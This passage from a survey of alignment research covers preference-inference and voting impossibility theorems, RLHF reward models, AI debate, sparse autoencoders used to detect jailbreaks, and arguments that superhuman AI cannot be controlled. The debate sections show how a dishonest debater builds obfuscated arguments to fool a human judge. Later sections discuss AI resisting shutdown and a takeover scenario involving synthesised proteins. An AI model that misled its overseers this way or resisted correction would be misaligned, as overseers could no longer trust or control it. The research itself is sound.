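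Großmann defends focusing on worst cases by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult situations. This argument is reasonable if the guarantee must cover every possible system, but the theorems do not rule out a guarantee that covers all inputs to one system chosen by a developer. Whether anyone could obtain such a guarantee for a large trained model depends on the practical difficulties of specification and scale.

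He also considers the reply that approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees that many uses do not need perfect behaviour, but warns that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion, and one failure could spread if an AI can copy itself or influence others. This argument depends on how often systems fail, how much damage each failure does and how quickly people can contain it, rather than on Rice's theorem or the trilemma. Developers can measure and improve all three factors.

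## Theorems about inferring and combining human preferences

Even a perfect verifier needs a property to check. If that property is "does what people want", developers must find out what each person wants and then combine those wishes when people disagree. Each step has an impossibility theorem, and some writers take these theorems to show that nobody can align AI with human values. Brcic and Yampolskiy list both results as proved, classifying the first as a limit on telling similar causes apart and the second as a trade-off. Großmann cites later work on combining preferences to argue that human values don't give alignment a unique, fixed target.

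### Separating wants from rationality

Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may be losing on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a theorem about this ambiguity in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers what people want from what they do.

This model of a person has two parts. The *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number, which is higher the more the person wants to take that action. The *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a *policy* π, a list of what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The program is given π but neither p nor R.

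For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and always chooses the option they value most, drinks tea. So does someone who values tea at −1 and coffee at 0, but always chooses the option they value least. Someone who doesn't care which they drink may also drink tea out of habit. Every reward function fits every policy if the planner ignores the reward.

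Further observation does not help, because the program already has the person's whole policy. Asking the person does not help either, since answers are also behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational tea hater would claim to love tea. An AI that mistook −R for R would work against the person it was meant to serve.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often settle such ambiguities by choosing the simplest explanation, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the opposite pair requires only two extra minus signs, so the two pairs are almost equally simple.

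Some absurd pairs are also close to the simplest possible. Adding a short instruction to apply p to R turns any program for the pair into a program for π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A pair in which the person wants nothing and just follows π needs only a line or two more code than π. So does a pair in which the person's only wish, in every situation, is to do exactly what they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic pair would be more complex than these, but they label this a conjecture. Such a pair would have to specify, for example, how strongly the last digits of people's social security numbers influence what they will pay for wine, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and π does not settle that. The result about opposite pairs is firmer, since it requires only a programming language that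 can express a minus sign briefly.

The same reasoning applies to physics, where a "law" that simply contains the whole history of the universe is nearly as simple as the best explanation by laws and starting conditions. This matters little to physicists, because both accounts make the same predictions. It matters more for an AI acting on someone's behalf, because R and −R predict the same behaviour but would lead the AI to take opposite actions. People may also have nothing like a reward function in their heads, in which case there is no true pair to find, but working out how to help them is no easier.

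### Assumptions about rationality

Inferring people's preferences from their choices requires assumptions about how the two are related. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and emphasise that observation alone cannot supply them. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. If someone drinks tea on 80 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, the odds are 4 to 1, so tea is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more than coffee. This assumption rules out the possibility that the person hates tea and systematically chooses what they dislike, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake. For example, someone who puts off a tax return every evening for a month would appear to want it to be late.

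Researchers disagree about how hard it is to find better assumptions. Hardly anyone believes that people systematically pursue the reverse of what they want, and people often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. However, excluding absurd cases is much easier than settling realistic ones. A gambler who keeps losing may lack self-control or may be paying for excitement, and sensible observers can disagree about which. Even people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions they are asked.

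The process behind the behaviour can provide more evidence. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has a better hand. If Alice were a short program, a reader who knew what its variables meant could tell from the code whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

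The theorem therefore rules out inferring what people want from their behaviour without assuming anything about their rationality. It still allows for an acceptable method based on plausible assumptions. People often guess correctly what others want, which suggests that such methods can work in ordinary cases.

### Arrow's theorem

Knowing what each person wants still leaves the problem of combining their preferences. Suppose that three people rank three possible chatbot replies:

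| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | A | B |
| Cara | B | C | A |

A chatbot can give reply A, B or C. Ann and Ben prefer A to B, Ann and Cara prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces no overall winner, because whichever reply the chatbot gives, two of the three people would prefer another one.

Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty is not confined to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of his conditions:

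- The rule works for any rankings that people may have.
- The group ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

A standard proof is also built on the voting cycle. A set of people is *decisive* over A and B if the group ranks A above B whenever everyone in the set does and everyone else disagrees. One can quickly show that a set that is decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair. Suppose Ann and Ben together are decisive. In the cycle, they both prefer A to B, so the group ranks A above B. If the group also ranks A above C, it sides with Ann against the other two, so Ann is decisive alone. If it does not, C is at least level with A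 and therefore above B, which sides with Ben against the other two, so Ben is decisive alone. The unanimity condition makes the set of all voters decisive, and repeating this step shrinks the decisive set until it contains one person, who is a dictator.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson that rules based on rankings have to relax independence. The *Borda count* does this by giving points for each position. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. With two points for first place and one for second, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people prefer blue to red. If green were removed, blue would win by three votes to two.

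Many other rules relax independence, and they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules each rank a different option first. Arrow's theorem leaves plenty of usable rules, but none meets all the conditions, so anyone who picks a rule also has to decide which flaw to accept.

### The response in welfare economics

One response was to restrict which rankings people can have. If the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, majority voting produces no cycles. The economist Amartya Sen instead blamed the lack of information in the rankings. If three people divide a cake by majority vote, two of them can always gain by taking some from the third, even if the third is the poorest, because the rankings do not show who is poor.

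Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when we know how strongly each person feels, if each person's welfare is measured on a separate scale. If welfare can be compared between people, several rules meet Arrow's other conditions, including maximising total welfare and maximising the welfare of whoever is worst off.

Such comparisons are open to dispute, and even if we accept them, we still have to choose a rule for combining people's welfare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding up people's welfare ranks the two replies equally, but multiplying it ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

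### Eckersley's turn to population ethics

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) attributes Arrow's result to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems. The first, a point made by Sen, is that preferences cannot be compared between people. The second is that voters need an incentive to be honest, but Arrow's theorem does not assume this. A related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite deals with honesty, which still matters for AI. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the score they think it deserves. If the developer used the median, the result would be 6 either way.

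Eckersley was more worried about population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. He used a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that rests on four plausible conditions. For example, suppose that everyone in population H has a welfare of 100, and that lives with a welfare of 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raising everyone in H to 101 and adding many people at 1 does not make the world worse.
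2. If there are enough added people, an equal world of the same size with everyone at 2 is at least as good.
3. A world of that size with everyone at 3 is better still.
4. H is at least as good as any world in which all lives are barely worth living, including the one with everyone at 3.

These comparisons form a cycle, so no ranking of the four worlds satisfies them all. Eckersley proposes that AI systems should be uncertain about their objectives. Every ranking violates at least one condition, so if a system assigns probabilities to different rankings, the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. If the system instead leaves some comparisons undecided, it must leave at least two undecided, because any three would determine the fourth.

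He concludes that AI systems in high-stakes uses should not rank every outcome. He admits that an undecided system still has to do something, such as ask a person or choose at random, and that none of the options is ideal. Some philosophers would rather give up one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem forces a choice between these responses but does not rule out an acceptable AI system.

### Arrow's theorem applied to human feedback

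Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a *reward model* that scores replies based on those comparisons. The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. When raters disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to a kind of vote.

Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all the conditions he set. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, infers from Arrow's theorem that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI democratically. But the lack of a unique rule becomes a problem only after someone drops a condition, because many rules then qualify. Mishra's suggestion that developers disclose their voting rules is a sensible response to that problem.

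Mishra also claims that universal alignment by human feedback is impossible, relying on a different theorem, Sen's *liberal paradox*. Letting two people each decide a private matter can conflict with a preference that everyone shares. Mishra's example has two raters and three statements about a political party. The first rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. If the first decides between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3, the result is 2, 3, 1. This is not a paradox, because the result respects the only preference they share, which is for 3 over 1. If the second rater ranked them 1, 2, 3, the example would work, because both raters would prefer 1 to 2 but the result would still put 2 above 1. The paradox also applies only when a single choice is made for everybody, and Mishra recommends separate models for particular groups, which avoids some of these conflicts.

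### Reward models that contradict every rater

If a reward model can give each reply any score, the standard training method ranks replies by their Borda counts, as Halpern and colleagues explain. It then never contradicts a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this guarantee can fail when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

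In their example, replies a, b and c have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose that two thirds of raters value both features equally and rank the replies a, b, c. The others dislike the first feature, ignore the second and rank the replies c, b, a. Because the two rankings are opposites, the best fit puts b's score halfway between the other two. With weights θ₁ and θ₂, the scores are 2θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁ + θ₂ and 0, so b is halfway only if θ₂ = 0, which means the second feature has no effect on the scores.

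Suppose we now add a near-copy of each reply, and the copy of c has the features (−0.01, 0.02). The weights barely change, so the model still scores replies almost entirely by the first feature. It therefore ranks the copy below c, even though every rater in both groups prefers the copy.

This is a worst-case claim about a family of training methods, and it doesn't establish how often real data cause such failures. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that uses the same kind of score, respects unanimous preferences, and follows the majority's preferences whenever they form a ranking that the model can express.

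Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that the failure also occurs when scores are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 replies, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Every fixed degree fails on some data, but a more flexible model may succeed where a simpler one fails. They also found that weighted sums respect unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the comparisons are spread equally over all directions in the feature space and the differences have equal length. Real comparisons are unlikely to be that regular, but developers can choose which ones to collect.

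### Lotteries and richer feedback

A developer can also stop requiring a single ranking. A *maximal lottery* chooses replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it in a majority vote on average. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it picks each reply a third of the time. In the colour example, it always picks blue, which a majority prefers to each of the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting such methods to AI training is not yet settled practice.

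A lottery based on pairwise votes still lacks the information that Sen considered important. If raters split evenly between two replies, one comparison per person cannot show whether they are nearly indifferent or bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of preferences in a population, and that response times also carry information about how strongly people feel. With such data, developers could aim for greater total welfare or a more equal distribution, but they would still have to choose between the two.

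## Two setbacks inside alignment research: debate and sparse autoencoders

Every way of combining raters' judgements assumes that the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. That becomes doubtful when an AI writes a thousand-page contract or a program that nobody has time to read. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to supervise such work, and one of their main ideas is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Other researchers try to check an AI by examining its internal activity, and in the mid-2020s many of them used a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Both methods met setbacks, and in each case people who had helped develop the method reported them.

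### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs on a game in which two of them take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The judge only has to check the last claim in dispute, not the whole argument. Suppose one AI says that a long contract lets a company cancel without paying. Its opponent points to a cancellation fee in clause 40, and the first AI answers that clause 41 waives the fee for this kind of customer. The judge then only has to read clause 41. If every claim breaks into ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument contains a million elementary claims, but the judge checks only one of them.

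Irving and his colleagues supported the idea with a comparison from complexity theory. A judge working alone in polynomial time is limited to problems in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose full solutions may be exponentially long. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. They left open whether debate would work with human judges and harder questions.

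### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, but most had a remedy. For example, an AI debater might use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. The remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent ask that copy what it meant.

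Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. Such an argument is long and contains a fatal error. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is.

They show with a logical example how to construct one. A dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F, and picks a statement A that nobody in the room can settle. The debater asserts A, and also A → F, which means "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so exactly one of them is false. The debater then defends each with another unsettled statement, B or C, which gives four steps. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the false step depends on A, B and C as follows:

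| What is actually true | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A and C | C → (A → F) |
| A but not C | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |
| B but not A | B → A |
| Neither A nor B | (B → A) → A |

If A, B and C are each as likely to be true as false, each of the four steps has a one in four chance of being the false one, so the honest debater can only guess. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps. A guess then finds the error in about one in a thousand debates, and in the rest the judge examines a correct step.

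The honest debater could say that the argument must contain an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument in which every step matters, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. A judge who rejects all such arguments stays sound, in the sense used for verifiers, but is no longer complete, because many true conclusions have no other kind of argument that a layperson could follow.

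Barnes and Christiano cautiously called the result a possible "important quantitative limitation" and said that judges could still trust arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Other researchers had already pointed out that perfect play might take too much computation. Their new finding was that human debaters could often create this situation on purpose, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Even so, when a reader summed up the finding as something experts can "generally" do for a false claim, the reply called it a great summary, although a set of physics problems could not support such a general claim.

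### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader suggested making the debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's mistakes. The reply was that this works only if the argument is short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems about debates of this kind.

In the simplest protocol, debater A carries out a computation and writes down every step, debater B names a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by repeating the computation, because every step is small enough for B to check. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself requires, even against an opponent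 with unlimited computing power.

They extended this to judgements on which people differ. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters vote on that study, and the first AI wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. The theorem requires that small changes in such probabilities change the final answer's probability by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed then depends on K, not on the length of the work, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step.

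The theorems assume that a person could in principle check the entire argument, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They do not cover an AI that reaches an answer quickly by methods whose human-readable version is too long to write out. Barnes and Christiano had worried about this case, and Brown-Cohen and his colleagues listed it as an open problem. Like the designers who worked around the 1985 consensus theorem, they had found a less demanding task that was still useful.

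### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that explore only a small part of a long argument. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. She earns points when she is right about the direction of his error and loses them when she is wrong. A human judges the last subclaim.

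Bob no longer has to find the error in an obfuscated argument. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

But Bob can give the same answer when Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. He is then only slightly wrong about each subclaim, but he can combine those small doubts to reject the conclusion. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is assigned at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion is assigned at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

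A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10, and a longer chain has a higher ρ, which is worse. Suppose instead that the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If each has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that at least a quarter are wrong is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

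Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that an honest Alice can always earn a minimum reward if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim. They also proved that for any dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward close to what a wrong answer deserves. If each claim has few subclaims, this Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the computing power he needs grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims. The proof uses the correct answers at every step to construct him, so it doesn't provide a practical way to build him, and developers would have to hope that training finds him.

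In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for other researchers, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) wrote that their work "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". They showed that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but readers risked mistaking this partial solution for a complete one. Barnes commented that the mathematics impressed her, but that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, since a judge can stay safe by ignoring suspicious arguments, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading", and Irving agreed with her comment.

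The main theorem of an early preprint was also wrong, because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are named on the corrected version of July 2026. That version still states the belief that no protocol of this kind can give a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average over many questions.

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gave a protocol that works on every individual question, for the same class of stable arguments. Bob can now win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it isn't, he picks a subclaim at random, weighted so that if her conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. An argument with three levels and 99 studies behind each claim has 970,299 elementary claims, but if ρ is 4, Bob catches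 a lie about once in 64 debates.

Li and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem about debate itself. If a protocol treats human judgement as a *black box*, using only people's answers to its questions and no other information about how they judge, it needs on the order of ρ^d questions for an argument d levels deep. To get further, they say, researchers must drop the black-box assumption, which all earlier theoretical work on debate had made. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a different change, replacing the two debaters with a single AI that has to prove its answer.

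### Tests with people and models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover hardly changed. In one sample debate, the prover broke claims into subclaims that had little to do with them. The training therefore failed before obfuscation could become a problem. Guan and Hou write that they never measured obfuscation and that their results do not refute the theory. But they also say the failure is structural and not due to model scale, which is hard to accept from an experiment whose largest model had eight billion parameters.

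Experiments with ready-made models are more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied 507 people's judgements of unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while talking to a single AI that argued for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent.

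People who choose correctly between two answers 57.6 per cent of the time are still not reliable supervisors. The debates were also short. In the study by Carro and colleagues, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Debates this short leave little room for an obfuscated argument. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the first paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) states that it tests only whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers.

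Training adds another difficulty. Carro and colleagues report that debaters in one 2026 experiment learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, while in another, debate training reduced cheating compared with a standard method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to the 2020 problem of obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

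### How sparse autoencoders work

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so people cannot simply read the list. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that rewrites the list x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M.$$

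Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern, called a *feature* or *latent*, and fᵢ measures how strongly it is present. M may be over 100,000, but training pushes nearly all the fᵢ to zero for any given text while keeping the sum close to x. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They read the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it stands for.

The most ambitious hope for sparse autoencoders was a complete and accurate list of the concepts a model uses, which developers could search for signs of deception. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues described the technique as effective at finding interpretable features and offered a better version. Their colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in their first progress update that their two main goals were to study sparse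 autoencoders further and apply them to larger models.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a practical test. They wanted to detect harmful requests from users, including those with a *jailbreak*, extra text meant to get around a model's safety training.

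The baseline was a *linear probe*, a one-layer classifier like Rosenblatt's perceptron. It took x as input and learned its weights from labelled examples. The alternative was a *sparse probe*, which used only a few of the autoencoder's features. Smith and colleagues trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected the sparse probe to do better on the unfamiliar prompts because it would have fewer chances to rely on accidental patterns.

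Accuracy here is how often a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

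The trouble came partly from information the autoencoder lost. When a linear probe was given the autoencoder's reconstruction of x instead of x itself, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one did not. The team removed such patterns from the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

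Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They called their own result "disheartening but not enough to pivot on" by itself, and also cited other groups' failures to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. They still expected the method to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and admitted that they couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such simple concept. In their summary they call the sparse probes "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar prompts, but in their detailed results they report only a small gap when the probes used five or more features.

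### Other comparisons and the case for discovery

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on many more datasets and found that simple methods could match the autoencoders, though they did not rule out other uses. The study is not fully independent of the Google DeepMind experiment, since two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both. But one might expect any bias to favor the autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline, and that they had "really wanted" the autoencoders to win.

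Smith and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biological misuse. Apollo Research, however, found that linear probes did better at detecting deception. The evidence on this kind of task was therefore mostly negative.

Critics objected to the choice of task. Someone with a concept in mind and thousands of labelled examples can train a probe for that concept. An autoencoder receives no labels, and its main attraction is that it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, argued that learning without labels is the only way to find something new. In a 2025 paper, Kenny Peng and colleagues similarly argued that people should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

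The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected for a different reason. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in this experiment, because it tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few understandable concepts. If it does not, the result is evidence against interpretability in general more than against autoencoders. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding to choose which features a classifier may rely on.

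Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons. He had also considered the autoencoders' known defects and the shortage of convincing successes, and thought that good uses of a really powerful tool should not be so hard to find. He agreed that most of the impressive applications were in discovery. He found it awkward to present his overall change of mind alongside a single experiment that had contributed to it. Some of the confusion arose because Smith and colleagues' post combined a narrow conclusion from the experiment with a much wider one drawn from everything they knew. Barnes and Christiano had avoided this problem by reporting an obstacle without saying whether others should keep working on debate.

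The discovery argument also has a weakness. In the question-mark case, Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that a simpler method, looking for the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe, could find similar flaws in data. A commenter replying to Marks thought it still unclear whether autoencoders generate hypotheses better than the alternatives, and Marks agreed with most of the comment.

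### Work since the decision

Google DeepMind continued to work on sparse autoencoders, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of them and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. That month its interpretability team also described a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on it and use whatever method works best.

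Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the question that Smith and colleagues could not answer with a real model. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder ought to find. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activity in ways that matter. But developers had often judged new designs by how well they reconstruct their input, and this experiment shows that a design can do fairly well on that measure while missing most of the features. Someone who uses an autoencoder for discovery can still test each feature it suggests, but should not treat the absence of a feature as evidence that the model lacks the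 concept.

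## Informal arguments that alignment will fail

The setbacks in debate and interpretability concerned particular methods, and researchers went on to try improved versions or other approaches. Some writers argue that no approach will succeed, at least in the time available, once AI systems become much more capable than people. Their arguments include a few deductive steps but rely mainly on analogies and forecasts.

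### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to alignment in about 2003. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists about forty reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI means AI with at least the broad abilities of a person.

The essay sets a low standard for success. Yudkowsky counts alignment as solved if anyone survives, and he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the textbook's contents to ReLUs, simple units that researchers took decades to adopt in place of more fragile ones. But he claims that nobody will find the simple solutions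 in time. The theorems about verification have little bearing on this claim because they concern guarantees.

The argument begins with the *first critical try*. If an unaligned AI above some level of ability would kill everyone, the first AI above that level must be aligned, because nobody would be left to try again. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is a forecast. Yudkowsky supports it with a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which then build deadly microscopic machines. He accepts that people would solve the problem within a century if they had unlimited retries.

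Yudkowsky also argues that training on outward behaviour does not determine an AI's inner goals. Two systems with different goals get the same score if they give the same outputs in training. This point is deductive and resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the same behaviour is compatible with many different preferences, but it does not show which goal training will produce. On that question, Yudkowsky relies mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. He calls human evolution the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, so the analogy rests on a single example.

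Yudkowsky also forecasts that methods which work on weak systems will fail on strong ones. Developers have to train AI where mistakes are survivable, then hope that the results hold when it is much more capable. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to match the developers' wishes in every case they test. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. He expects particular trouble with *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, because being switched off would prevent an AI from achieving almost any goal. MIRI looked for a formula for an agent that would accept shutdown but did not find one.

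He thinks that staying with weak systems would not solve the problem, because somebody else would build a dangerous one within months or years. In his view, the first developers would need an AI strong enough to prevent that. His example is an AI that could destroy every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He does not recommend this and uses it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

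Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown rather than designed, and compare alignment to building a space probe that engineers cannot reach after launch. The title is stronger than the usual claim. MIRI (2026) writes that if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe", which allows that other methods or luck could prevent it.

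### Arguments that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that people cannot control superintelligence at all. In *On Controllability of AI*, he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately in the middle of the road. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over somewhere safe. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one. Under *delegated* control, it decides for itself where the passenger should go. Yampolskiy argues that the passenger gives up control at each stage in exchange for safety.

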